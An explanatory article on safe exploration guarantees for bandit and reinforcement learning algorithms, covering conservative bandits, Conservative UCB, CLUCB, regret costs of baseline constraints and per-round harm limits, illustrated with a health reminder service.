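# Safe exploration guarantees for online learners acting on real users

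## What does a safe exploration guarantee promise?

Safe exploration means letting a program learn by trial and error while keeping the damage from its errors small. A safe exploration guarantee is a mathematical result showing that, under stated assumptions, the loss or harm from this learning will very probably stay within a limit chosen beforehand. Safe exploration matters most for online learners, programs that keep changing how they treat people while serving them, because every experiment affects a real user. Examples include a news site that tries out headlines on its readers and a health app that varies its reminders.

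*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the mathematics of bandit algorithms to a 1933 paper by Thompson and to the design of medical trials that would yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Such algorithms now choose news stories, prices and advertisements. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists Uber, Expedia and the payments company Adyen among the documented users of one recent method.

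### Why a learner must sometimes send a worse message

Suppose a service sends each user one reminder to book a check-up, and the reminder succeeds if the user books. The staff have used the same text for years and know that it succeeds half the time. They have now written several alternatives, but nobody knows whether any of them works better.

Each user is one round. In round $t$ the service picks an action $a_t$ (which message to send) and receives a reward $r_t$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each message $a$ has a true success rate $\mu(a)$, which is $\mu_0 = 0.5$ for the existing message. The learner sees only the reward of the action it chose, which makes this a bandit problem. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some information $x$ about the user, such as age or location, before choosing. A policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives the probability of sending message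 $a$ to a user with information $x$. The baseline is the policy already in place, which here sends the existing message to everyone.

The problem is that the service sees only how a user responds to the reminder it sent. If a user ignored the old reminder, the service will never find out whether they would have answered a new one. Slivkins asks how an algorithm that always chooses the first option would know whether the second is better.

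Trying each option once is not enough either. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two options, one that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A "greedy" learner tries both once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better option fails its first trial, so its average is zero and the learner never picks it again. The message service would then drop a message with a success rate of 0.75 after one failure, and would get about 2,500 fewer successes over the next 10,000 users.

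Before anyone has received a message, the learner cannot tell whether its success rate is 0.2 or 0.75. The learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action partly to learn its effect, at the risk that the action is worse than a known one.

How many users must receive a new message before the service can trust it? A lower confidence bound gives an answer. This is a number computed from data that lies below the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small error probability fixed in advance. If $n$ users received the message and a share $\hat\mu$ of them booked, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

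$$L = \hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose 62 of 100 users booked and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $L$ is 0.498, just below the baseline's 0.5, so the apparent improvement could still be luck. With the same share among 400 users, $L$ rises to 0.559. This formula is valid only if the data are checked once, after a number of users fixed in advance. A learner checks the data after each user, so it needs a much wider margin. Foster and Rakhlin use a margin that holds for all messages at every moment. In a run of 10,000 users with two messages, it is 0.34 after 400 users, compared with 0.06 for a single check. Sharper formulas exist, but repeated checking always requires a somewhat wider margin.

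### Why low regret leaves the first users exposed

The usual measure of a bandit algorithm is its regret, the reward lost by not having played the best action from the start. If the best message has success rate $\mu^*$, the regret after $T$ users is

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t).$$

The regret of a good algorithm grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per user shrinks towards zero. A well-known example, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), always picks the action whose success rate could plausibly be highest. With $K$ messages to choose from, its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

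Regret is a total, however, so it does not show which users bore the loss. Suppose the service sends a new message to its first 1,000 users, finds that its success rate is only 0.2, and returns to the old message for the rest of its million users. The regret is 300 successes, or 0.0003 per user, which is excellent. But the first 1,000 users booked 200 check-ups, when they would have booked 500 with the old message. If the service had committed to never falling more than 10% behind the old message in total bookings, it would have been violating that commitment from the first user until about the 6,000th.

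Slivkins's textbook describes one such method, which tries every option a fixed number of times and then commits to the best performer. The method has a respectable regret bound, but Slivkins calls its performance during the trial phase "terrible". More sophisticated algorithms have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, point out that online algorithms have no guarantee on their performance while they learn, especially at the start, when they explore most.

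*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) simulates learners that show each user two items and observe only which one the user prefers. In the first test, over 10,000 rounds, a standard algorithm had the lowest regret of the three methods compared. But the running total of its item quality, averaged over 50 simulated problems, dropped to 83.9% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds. In a second test, which required 98%, another standard algorithm began at 86.2% and took about 190 rounds to reach the required level. Versions with a built-in limit stayed above the required level in both tests, but had 1.39 and 2.69 times the regret. Deb and colleagues tuned their algorithms beyond the settings their proofs cover, so the results illustrate the problem and the added regret but don't confirm the theorems.

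### The common form of a guarantee

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the wider field in which an action can also change the situation the learner faces next, worried about such losses before the bandit results appeared. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) divide the earlier work into methods that change the learner's objective, for instance by penalising variable outcomes, and methods that change how it explores, for instance by letting it ask a teacher for advice. They also note that most exploration methods ignore the risk of actions. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, knew of no work in that literature that enforced a limit on lost reward during learning.

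Their own starting point is a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% short of its usual revenue at any time. Writing $\alpha$ for this tolerance, they require that

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad\text{for every } t,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the message service, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the messages sent to the first $t$ users must have an expected total of at least $0.45t$ successes, whether $t$ is ten or ten thousand.

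Most guarantees in the field are variations on this one. Under stated assumptions, a named quantity $Q_t$ stays above a threshold $c_t$ at all the times in some set $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\Pr\big(Q_t \ge c_t \text{ for every } t\in\mathcal{T}\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

For a guarantee about harm the inequality inside the brackets turns round, and the quantity stays below a limit.

The parameter $\delta$ bounds the chance that a run ever breaks its safety limit, not the share of users who come to harm. If many separate services ran the same algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$, at most about one in twenty would ever break its limit. In all the others, some users would still receive worse messages than before.

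The guaranteed quantity is also an expected value. Wu and colleagues add up the true success rates of the messages sent, which leaves out the luck of individual users. If the limit applied to raw counts instead, the existing system would often violate it by chance. When ten users all receive the old message, there is a 38% probability that four or fewer will book, which is below the required 4.5.

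Some authors weaken the probability statement. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) defines *Seldonian* algorithms as those that keep the probability of undesirable behaviour at or below $\delta$. It focuses mostly on "quasi-Seldonian" versions, which achieve this only approximately, because the exact ones tend to need too much data to be practical. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) drop $\delta$ and limit the expected harm instead. They acknowledge that a limit on expected harm is usually tighter but permits occasional violations, while a high-probability limit is more cautious and protects better against the bad cases.

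### Three families of guarantee

Kazerouni and colleagues divide the subject by when the check takes place. In the online case, the learner is already serving people, and the guarantee has to constrain it while it runs. Before each message, the algorithm checks whether the next experiment could push the running total below the limit, and if so, it sends the old message. Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB is an algorithm of this kind.

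In the offline case, the service keeps its current policy (the baseline) fixed while it collects a batch of data, then computes a new policy from that data. The new policy replaces the baseline only if a release test on the data shows, with error probability at most $\delta$, that the new policy meets a set standard. Researchers call this safe policy improvement.

A release test needs an estimate of how the candidate would perform, and often the only data come from the old policy. Off-policy evaluation, the third family, produces such estimates. Its main technique, importance weighting, counts each recorded outcome more heavily when the new policy would have taken that action more often than the old one did. Prinster and colleagues explain that this can work because the service's operators know exactly how often each policy would send a message, even though they don't know how users will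 respond to it. If users stay the same, those frequencies are the only difference between the old data and the new situation.

The families depend on one another. A release test exposes nobody to the new policy until the evidence has been gathered, but that evidence depends on earlier exploration. If the old system sent everyone the same reminder, its records contain no outcomes for any other reminder, and no calculation can supply them. Some users must receive the alternatives first, and a limit on a running learner is one way to keep that stage tolerable.

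### What to ask of a guarantee

Two guarantees can have the same form and protect users very differently. Comparing them requires knowing which quantity each one limits, which users that quantity is averaged over, what it is compared with, when the limit applies and which assumptions it depends on.

The quantity that a guarantee limits may be narrower than it sounds. Deb and colleagues apply the limit to the better of the two items a user sees, so any pair that includes the baseline item counts as safe, however poor the other item is. They chose this deliberately so that the algorithm can learn something even when it falls back on the baseline, but it means the algorithm can show a user a bad option without violating the guarantee.

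An average over users can also hide harm to one group. Suppose a service has equal numbers of younger and older users, and its baseline message succeeds with half of each group. A new message that succeeds with 70% of younger users and 30% of older ones has the same overall success rate as the baseline. The service could send it to everyone and stay within the 10% limit at every moment in expectation, even though older users' booking rate would fall from 50% to 30%. A contextual learner that sees each user's age could avoid this, but a limit on the total does not require it to.

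A guarantee relative to the baseline allows poor performance if the baseline is poor. If the old reminder had worked for 10% of users, a 10% tolerance would accept a success rate of 9%. Prinster and colleagues instead use a fixed limit. The person deploying their method sets the highest acceptable rate of, for example, false medical claims, and the method keeps the expected rate at or below it. The method requires an initial policy that already meets the limit.

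Guarantees differ in when the constraint must hold. A cumulative constraint applies to the running total, so good earlier rounds can offset bad later ones. After sending the old reminder to 1,000 users, the service could send one with a success rate of 0.2 to the next 200 and still be within its 10% limit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a per-round constraint, which requires every action to earn at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's reward in that round. Under this constraint, the service could never send the message with a rate of 0.2. A more lenient constraint would require only that the total be high enough on the last day. Wu and colleagues show that this leniency does little to reduce worst-case regret when success rates stay fixed, because their lower bound on that regret holds even if the limit applies only at the end.

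A guarantee also depends on assumptions, some of them indispensable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) recall the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two untried actions is unboundedly good and the other is unboundedly bad. A learner cannot tell them apart beforehand, so it can only guess, and no guarantee is possible. Every method has to rule this case out. According to Liaw and Plaut, methods with a safe baseline generally do so by assuming that a single round can do only limited damage and that the baseline exceeds the safety threshold by a known margin. Both assumptions hold by construction in the message service, because one failed reminder loses at most one booking, and the old message, at 0.5, exceeds the threshold of 0.45 by 0.05 for every user who receives it.

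## How can a learner explore without falling below the existing system?

Conservative bandits are bandit algorithms that explore only as fast as the reward they have already earned allows. Wu and colleagues designed the first ones. They turn the constraint introduced above, an expected total of at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$ at every $t$, into a running account, the budget:

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t.$$

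The constraint holds as long as the budget never drops below zero. Each user who gets the old message adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget. In the message service, where $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 0.05. A message with a success rate of 0.2 takes out 0.25, and a message that never works takes out 0.45. Any message with a success rate above 0.45 adds to the budget, even if it is slightly worse than the old one.

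Before the service first tries a new message, it has to allow for the possibility that the message never works. It therefore needs 0.45 in the budget, and nine users who receive the old message add exactly that much. The tenth user can then receive the new one. Unused budget never expires, so a cumulative constraint permits bursts of harm.

### Conservative UCB, step by step

The service does not know the true success rates, so it cannot compute the budget itself. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a lower confidence bound on the budget instead. For each new user it does the following:

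1. For every new message $i$, it takes the share of successes so far and adds and subtracts a margin $\sqrt{\psi(N_i)/N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of users who have received that message. One valid choice is $\psi(s) = 2\ln(Ks^3/\delta)$, with $K$ the number of new messages. The old message needs no margin if its success rate is known.
2. It picks the message with the highest upper bound, as ordinary UCB would.
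3. It adds up the lower bounds of all messages sent so far, including the one it is about to send, and subtracts $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$.
4. If the result is zero or more, it sends the chosen message. Otherwise it sends the old one.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the margins are wide enough for every message at every moment. When they are, the true budget is at least as large as the computed one, so no trial can push the true budget below zero. Sending the old message only raises it.

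Suppose there is one new message, its observed success share stays at 0.62, and $\delta = 0.05$. For about the first 85 trials, the margin is so wide that the lower bound is zero, and only one user in ten gets the new message. The lower bound then rises. Because step 3 applies the current bound to all past trials, the estimated loss from the early trials shrinks, and the new message can be sent more often. After about 480 trials and 1,240 old messages, each trial raises the lower bound enough to permit the next, so every later user receives the new message. This approach yields about 150 fewer bookings than sending the new message from the start.

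Much of this requirement comes from the width of the margin. Wu and colleagues' formula is designed to handle rewards noisier than simple successes and failures. A margin fitted to success-or-failure data would be half as wide, and the same calculation would require only about 240 old messages.

### The price in regret

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB meets the constraint at all times and has regret

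$$R(T) = O\!\left(\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of users, $K$ is the number of new messages, and $L = \psi(T)$ is a factor that grows logarithmically with $T$ and $1/\delta$. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the regret added by the safety constraint. The second term's denominator, $\alpha\mu_0$, is what each old message adds to the budget, so halving the tolerance $\alpha$ doubles that term.

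The proof counts how often the algorithm falls back on the old message. Consider the last time it does so. The budget test has just failed, which means that the old messages have saved less than the trials appear to have cost. For a message with success rate $\mu_i$ and $N$ trials, the apparent cost is at most

$$N\big((1-\alpha)\mu_0-\mu_i\big) + \sqrt{LN}.$$

If $\mu_i$ is above $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, the first part is negative and grows in proportion to $N$, while the uncertainty in the second part grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, so the sum reaches a maximum and then falls. In the example above, the maximum is about 62 and each old message offsets 0.05, so it takes 1,240 old messages to offset the maximum. If $\mu_i$ is lower, UCB soon stops proposing the message, because a message whose rate is $\Delta_i$ below the best gets at most about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ trials. Either way, the sum has an upper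 limit. Dividing these limits by $\alpha\mu_0$ bounds the number of old messages, and multiplying by the reward that each one forgoes gives the second term of the bound. If the old message is already the best, it forgoes no reward and the second term is zero.

A simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to send only the old message until the budget could cover UCB's worst-case regret, then run UCB without further checks. This multiplies the main regret term by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term. With four new messages and a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, UCB's regret is 2,000 successes, Conservative UCB's is 2,080 and BudgetFirst's is 40,000. BudgetFirst's regret is so much higher because it delays exploration to prepare for losses, most of which never occur.

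No algorithm can avoid the added term altogether. Wu and colleagues show that if an algorithm meets the constraint in expectation whatever the success rates of the new messages, then for some of those rates its regret is at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{c\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{\sqrt{c}}\right\},\qquad c = 16e+8\approx 51.5,$$

provided that $T$ is large enough relative to $K$. In the worst case, Conservative UCB is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

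In a simulation, the default action had a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative had a mean of 0.6, and three had means of 0.4. With a 10% tolerance, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of UCB. At 10,000 rounds, the gap between them was larger for smaller tolerances. Another algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the limit only in the last round, had low regret but broke the limit early on.

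### When success rates follow no pattern

These results assume that each message has a fixed success rate. In the adversarial setting, the outcomes of the new messages can follow any sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm. Wu and colleagues assume that the default's reward is constant, track the rewards actually received, and play the default whenever one more failure could break the limit. The regret added by the safety constraint rises to order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, so the factor of 20 in the message service becomes 400. They could not tell whether this increase is unavoidable or comes from their algorithm or proof.

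*Prudent-Banker* (2026) criticizes the $(1-\alpha)$ constraint for letting a learner fall behind the best policy by an amount proportional to $\alpha T$. The constraint alone allows this, but Conservative UCB's regret bound rules it out when success rates are fixed. *Prudent-Banker* aims for stronger protection, with a total loss against the baseline that stays constant however long the learner runs.

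If the baseline always takes the same action, as when a service has always sent everyone the same reminder, such a limit generally forces regret proportional to $T$ against other actions. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) credits Tor Lattimore with showing in 2015 how sharply this problem differs between learners that see every action's reward and learners that see only the reward of the action they take. The learner can avoid regret proportional to $T$ if the baseline takes every action with some probability, because the baseline's rounds then also provide information about every action. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses such a baseline and lets the loss against it grow logarithmically.

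### Learning across different users

Conservative UCB learns about each message separately and ignores differences between users. Kazerouni and colleagues extended the method to contextual linear bandits. A list of $d$ numbers, $\phi$, describes each combination of user and message, for example the user's age and the length of the text. The expected reward is $\langle\theta^*,\phi\rangle$, the sum of these numbers weighted by an unknown list $\theta^*$. What the service learns from one user then helps it predict how others will respond.

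Their algorithm, conservative linear UCB (CLUCB), keeps a confidence set $C_t$ of weights that are still plausible given the data. It finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. Before taking that action, it checks the constraint under the least favourable ones:

$$\min_{\theta\in C_t}\Big\langle\theta,\ \phi_{\text{new}}+\sum_{\text{past trials}}\phi\Big\rangle + \sum_{\text{baseline rounds}} r_b \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{all rounds}} r_b,$$

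where $r_b$ is the baseline's expected reward in a given round. If the inequality fails, CLUCB takes the baseline's action. The minimum uses a single $\theta$ for all the trials together. The weights that make one trial look worst may make another look good, so this check is less pessimistic than adding up a separate worst case for each trial.

CLUCB needs the baseline only a limited number of times. Let $n$ be the number of baseline rounds up to the last one, $m$ the number of trials by then, $r$ the baseline's lowest expected reward in any round, and $\Delta$ the smallest amount by which the baseline falls short of the best action. Leaving out constants, Kazerouni and colleagues show that

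$$\alpha r\, n \;\le\; -m(\Delta+\alpha r) + d\sqrt{m}\,\ln m.$$

The right-hand side is positive only while $m$ is small, so $n$ is at most of order $d^2/\big(\alpha r(\Delta+\alpha r)\big)$, up to logarithmic factors, however long the service runs. Once the learner has found good actions, the surplus from those actions grows faster than the remaining uncertainty.

Kazerouni and colleagues present this as an improvement on Conservative UCB, whose bound on the regret added by caution grows with $\ln T$. The advantage depends on keeping $\delta$ fixed. Du, Wang and Huang (2021) point out in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* that researchers usually set $\delta = 1/T$, which makes CLUCB's added regret grow logarithmically too.

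In simulations with 100 actions and the tenth-best action as the baseline, CLUCB never broke the limit during the first 1,000 rounds. Ordinary linear UCB broke the limit in many of those rounds, especially when the tolerance was small. Over 40,000 rounds, CLUCB's regret per round approached that of linear UCB.

### Making the check less cautious

In simulations by Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, most of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from underestimating its budget rather than from the constraint itself. A version given its true budget had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, while the normal version had much higher regret.

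The newer algorithm makes two changes. First, it replaces the lower bounds for past actions with the total reward actually received, minus a margin for luck. This margin is smaller because it covers only the noise in a single sum, not the uncertainty about each action. Second, when the most promising action is too risky, the older algorithms go straight to the baseline, but the newer one looks for the most promising action among those that pass the safety check. That action may still teach the learner something.

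To test the changes, they generated 70 problems with ten actions each and a 5% tolerance, and reported the one where their algorithm had the smallest advantage. The new margin alone cut regret by 43% over a million rounds, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. They also used a set of joke ratings to simulate a recommender meeting a new user, and their algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB. Their theoretical bound is of the same order as before, so the evidence for improvement is mainly experimental.

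Garcelon and colleagues also relax the constraint so that it applies only at regular checkpoints, as when a manager reviews the figures every few days. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, their bound on the added regret falls to zero. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' lower bound, which is the larger of two terms. Beyond roughly $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ users (400 per new message in the example, ignoring constants), the larger term is the ordinary regret from learning without the constraint.

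Du and colleagues instead tighten the constraint. Their algorithm, GenCB, keeps the reward actually received above $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$ with certainty, whereas the other methods keep the expected reward above it with high probability. GenCB needs no confidence bounds to check this threshold. It adds up the rewards received so far, assumes the next reward will be zero, and explores if the total would still be above the threshold. The added regret does not grow with $T$, and in their simulations it was lower than that of Conservative UCB and CLUCB.

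Certainty is possible because the default option has a known, constant reward, like the interest on a bank deposit. Du and colleagues also allow the reward to vary within a known range, as long as the lower end is above zero. The message service does not meet this condition because its old reminder can fail.

### What if nobody knows the baseline's value?

Conservative UCB and CLUCB both assume that the baseline's expected reward is known. Kazerouni and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a company usually has plenty of data on its current system. But the company may have changed its service recently, or may know only the overall success rate and not the rate for each kind of user. If it believes the old reminder works for 45% of users when the true figure is 50%, a 10% tolerance allows the success rate to fall to 40.5%, which is 19% below the true baseline.

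Wu and colleagues answer the objection by estimating the old message's success rate along with the others. The check uses low estimates for the learner's successes so far and a high estimate for the successes the old message would have had. The regret bound keeps the same form, with one constant rising from 6 to 7. Not knowing the rate also made little difference in their simulation.

Kazerouni and colleagues do the same for the linear case in an algorithm called CLUCB2. Garcelon and colleagues later used that name for a different method. Kazerouni's version requires a low estimate of the learner's reward to exceed $(1-\alpha)$ times a high estimate of the baseline's, after removing the part the two share. Its regret grows with $T$ at the same rate as before, but the fixed regret that caution adds is now of order $1/(\alpha r)^2$, which is higher than CLUCB's when the baseline is far from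 the best policy.

Estimating the two rewards separately can understate how safe an action is, as Cheng (2026) shows in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* with an example of two identical actions. Suppose a new reminder is word for word the same as the old one, and the service knows only that their common success rate lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The separate check compares the new reminder's lowest value, 0.45, with 0.495, which is 90% of the old one's highest value, and so deducts 0.045 from the budget for the trial. The trial actually adds at least 0.045, because the new reminder exceeds the 90% requirement by 10% of the common rate, which is at least 0.45.

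Cheng's method puts one bound on the difference between the two rewards, so errors that affect both largely cancel. A second version also applies the latest evidence to all earlier decisions. Cheng simulated both for 200 rounds, starting with 20 rounds of past data and allowing a 5% tolerance. When the past data covered varied actions, the separate check fell back on the baseline in 88.2% of rounds. The single bound reduced this to 19.4%, and the second version reduced it to 0.5%.

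When the only past data came from the baseline, as is often the case for a real service, the single bound hardly helped, and the learner still fell back in 91.8% of rounds. Only the second version lowered that figure, to 12.1%. None of these methods broke the limit, while linear UCB without a check broke it in 16.4% of runs with baseline-only data. The simulated rewards were exactly linear, the learner was given the noise level, and nothing changed over time. Cheng does not claim that the results carry over to live traffic.

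### When an action changes what happens next

The budget is harder to manage in reinforcement learning, where actions can have lasting effects. Suppose the service sends each user several reminders over a year, and a pushy one makes the user stop reading them. Going back to the old reminder will not restore the old success rate, because the user is now in a state that the old policy would never have led to. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, identify the main new difficulty as the fact that playing the baseline may not rebuild the budget straight away.

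The CUCRL2 algorithm works in episodes. At the start of each, it uses all the data so far, including data from the baseline, to build a set of plausible models of how actions lead to rewards and new situations. It computes the policy that does best under the most optimistic model. It then uses pessimistic models to estimate the total reward of this policy and the policies it used earlier, allowing for the time each policy needs to settle down. If the total is high enough, it follows the new policy for the episode. Otherwise, it follows the baseline.

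Total regret still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, as it would without the constraint. But CUCRL2 may have to use the baseline for up to about $\sqrt{T}$ steps, whereas CLUCB's limit on baseline steps stays fixed for a given $\delta$. The proof also assumes that every policy can eventually get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent damage, such as a user blocking the service for good. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without a fixed end date needs this assumption.

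In a test on a simulated shop that decides each month how much stock to order, the baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best possible policy earned 0.603. The unconstrained algorithm broke the limit in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, while CUCRL2 never did.

The problem is easier when each episode has a fixed length and starts from the same situation, for instance if every user began a new course of reminders without any history. The budget then works almost as in a bandit, with whole episodes in place of single messages. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) describes an algorithm from 2022, Budget-Exploration, for this setting. Up to logarithms, safety adds

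$$\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)}$$

to its regret, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions, $\Delta_0$ the baseline's shortfall against the best policy, and $\kappa$ the loss that the operator tolerates. As with CLUCB, the price stays roughly constant as the number of episodes grows, and it vanishes if the baseline is already the best policy.

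### Neural networks in place of linear models

CLUCB's guarantee fails if rewards are not a weighted sum of the features. For example, a reminder might work well only for young people in cities and old people in the country. Neural networks can learn such patterns, but it is hard to construct reliable confidence sets for their predictions. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2024) gives a method that does not need them. It uses costs instead of rewards, so the constraint keeps the learner's total expected cost below $(1+\alpha)$ times the baseline's.

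Their first algorithm, C-SquareCB, predicts the cost of every action and then draws one at random. An action $a$ with predicted cost $\hat y_a$ has probability

$$p_a = \frac{1}{K+\gamma(\hat y_a-\hat y_{\min})},$$

where $K$ is now the number of all actions and $\hat y_{\min}$ the lowest predicted cost. The remaining probability goes to the action with that lowest cost. Actions that look much worse come up rarely, and $\gamma$ rises with the number of trials, which makes them rarer still. Before taking the action, the algorithm adds up the predicted costs of all trials, the known costs of the baseline rounds and a safety margin. If the total is too high, it takes the baseline's action.

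The margin reflects how far off the network's predictions could have been in total. Deb and colleagues can limit this error because the network learns from each outcome and its accumulated squared error grows slowly. For a sufficiently wide network, and under further technical assumptions, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ plus an added term for caution that grows with $\ln T$. A second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces $T$ in the main term with the total cost of the best policy, up to logarithms, which makes the bound much smaller when the best policy rarely fails. Both algorithms require the baseline's expected costs to be known, so the replies to that objection for simpler models do not yet cover them.

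The margin in the proof is also very wide. After $m$ trials it is $16\sqrt{m(\mathrm{Reg}+\ln(4/\delta))}$, where $\mathrm{Reg}$, the limit on the network's accumulated error, is at least 1. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is at least 37 after one trial, although the loss from that trial is at most 1. If the message service counted each failure as a loss of 1, every old message would add 0.05 to its budget. The service would need to send about 740 old messages before it could try a new message a second time.

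Deb and colleagues compared both algorithms with the linear method on six public classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems of 5,000 rounds. The learner chose a category for each item and found out only whether it was right. Both algorithms had lower regret than the linear method. In a further test on four datasets, both algorithms stayed within the limit, while versions without the safety check broke it in some rounds. The baseline in these experiments always picked the same category, which is an easy standard to stay close to, and the items were stored records that could not react to how the learner treated them.

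## How can a learner keep a harm limit in every round?

The bursts of harm that a cumulative constraint permits can be very large. In the message service, each old message adds 0.05 to the budget, so after a million of them the budget is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50{,}000.$$

A message that never works takes out 0.45. The service could therefore send such a message to the next

$$\frac{50{,}000}{0.45} \approx 111{,}000$$

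users without breaking the constraint. It would then have 500,000 expected bookings from about 1,111,000 users, which is the required 45%. Some 55,500 people would have missed a check-up that the old reminder would have led them to book.

No sensible algorithm would do this. With $\delta = 0.05$ and one new message that never works, Conservative UCB would give up on the message after about 144 trials, because the message's upper bound would by then be below 0.5. But this protection comes from the algorithm's search for good messages, since the constraint alone would allow all 111,000 trials.

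A per-round constraint rules out such bursts, because good earlier rounds earn the learner no credit.

### Limits on reward and limits on harm

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, put the limit on expected reward. The learner knows a baseline action with an expected reward of at least $b_0$. In each round $t$, it must, with probability at least $1-\delta_t$, choose an action whose expected reward is at least $b$, a threshold somewhat below $b_0$. They call $b_0 - b$ an exploration budget for the round. With a threshold of 0.45, the message service has a budget of 0.05 per user. An old message adds the same amount under the cumulative constraint, but here the unused part does not carry over to the next round.

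*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) sets the threshold at $(1-\alpha)$ times a baseline that can vary from round to round. One of its examples is a clinical trial in which every therapy must be expected to work nearly as well as the established one. The case for a per-round limit is clearest in medicine, since good results for later patients do not make up for a bad treatment given to an earlier one.

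A learner that meets the per-round limit also meets the cumulative one, as long as the error probabilities $\delta_t$ sum to at most $\delta$. This condition matters in a long run because, if each of a million rounds had an error probability of 5%, the limit could fail in 50,000 of them on average. Khezeli and Bitar kept the sum from exceeding 0.1 in their simulation by making $\delta_t$ shrink in proportion to $1/t^2$.

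Other work limits a harm that is separate from the reward. In Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, the learner observes both a reward and a cost after each action. Writing $c(a)$ for the expected cost of action $a$ and $\tau$ for the limit, they require

$$c(a_t) \le \tau \quad\text{for every } t,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. One of their examples is a company deciding how to send notifications from its app. The reward is the customer's engagement, and the cost reflects the chance that the customer tires of the notifications and opts out.

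Harm limits make learning harder than reward limits do, because a harm limit may forbid the action with the highest reward. The best permitted action may then lie exactly at the limit, where its safety is hardest to confirm. A reward limit always permits the best action, because that action does at least as well as the baseline.

### How the set of permitted actions grows

Suppose the message service now has to choose how often to send its reminder, at any frequency $x$ from 0 to 1 per day. A user complains with probability $\theta x$, where $\theta$ is unknown, and the service has set a limit of 0.1 on this probability.

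Even with daily reminders, the probability of a complaint cannot exceed 1, so $\theta$ is at most 1. The service can therefore start safely at $x = 0.1$ without any data. It then counts complaints and computes an upper confidence bound $\bar\theta$ on $\theta$. Every frequency up to $0.1/\bar\theta$ meets the limit for all values of $\theta$ still plausible.

| Upper bound on $\theta$ | Highest permitted frequency | In practice |
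|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | one reminder every ten days |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | one every five days |
| 0.35 | 0.286 | two a week |

If the true value is $\theta = 0.3$, the highest safe frequency is 0.333, and the service approaches it from below. With the single-check formula from the start and $\delta = 0.05$, it takes about 3,700 users at $x = 0.1$ to lower the bound on $\theta$ to 0.5, and a further 15,000 at $x = 0.2$ to lower it to 0.35. At $x = 0.1$, this second step would have taken about 60,000 users, because complaints are rarer at low frequencies and provide less information about $\theta$.

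Most algorithms for per-round limits follow the same pattern when an action has many features instead of one. Safe-LUCB, from *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), begins with a pure exploration phase, picking actions at random from a small set that is safe for any weights up to a known maximum size, just as $x = 0.1$ was safe for any $\theta$ up to 1. It then estimates the weights and keeps a confidence set of those that remain plausible. In each later round, it considers only actions that meet the limit under all the weights in the confidence set, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward under the most favourable of those weights.

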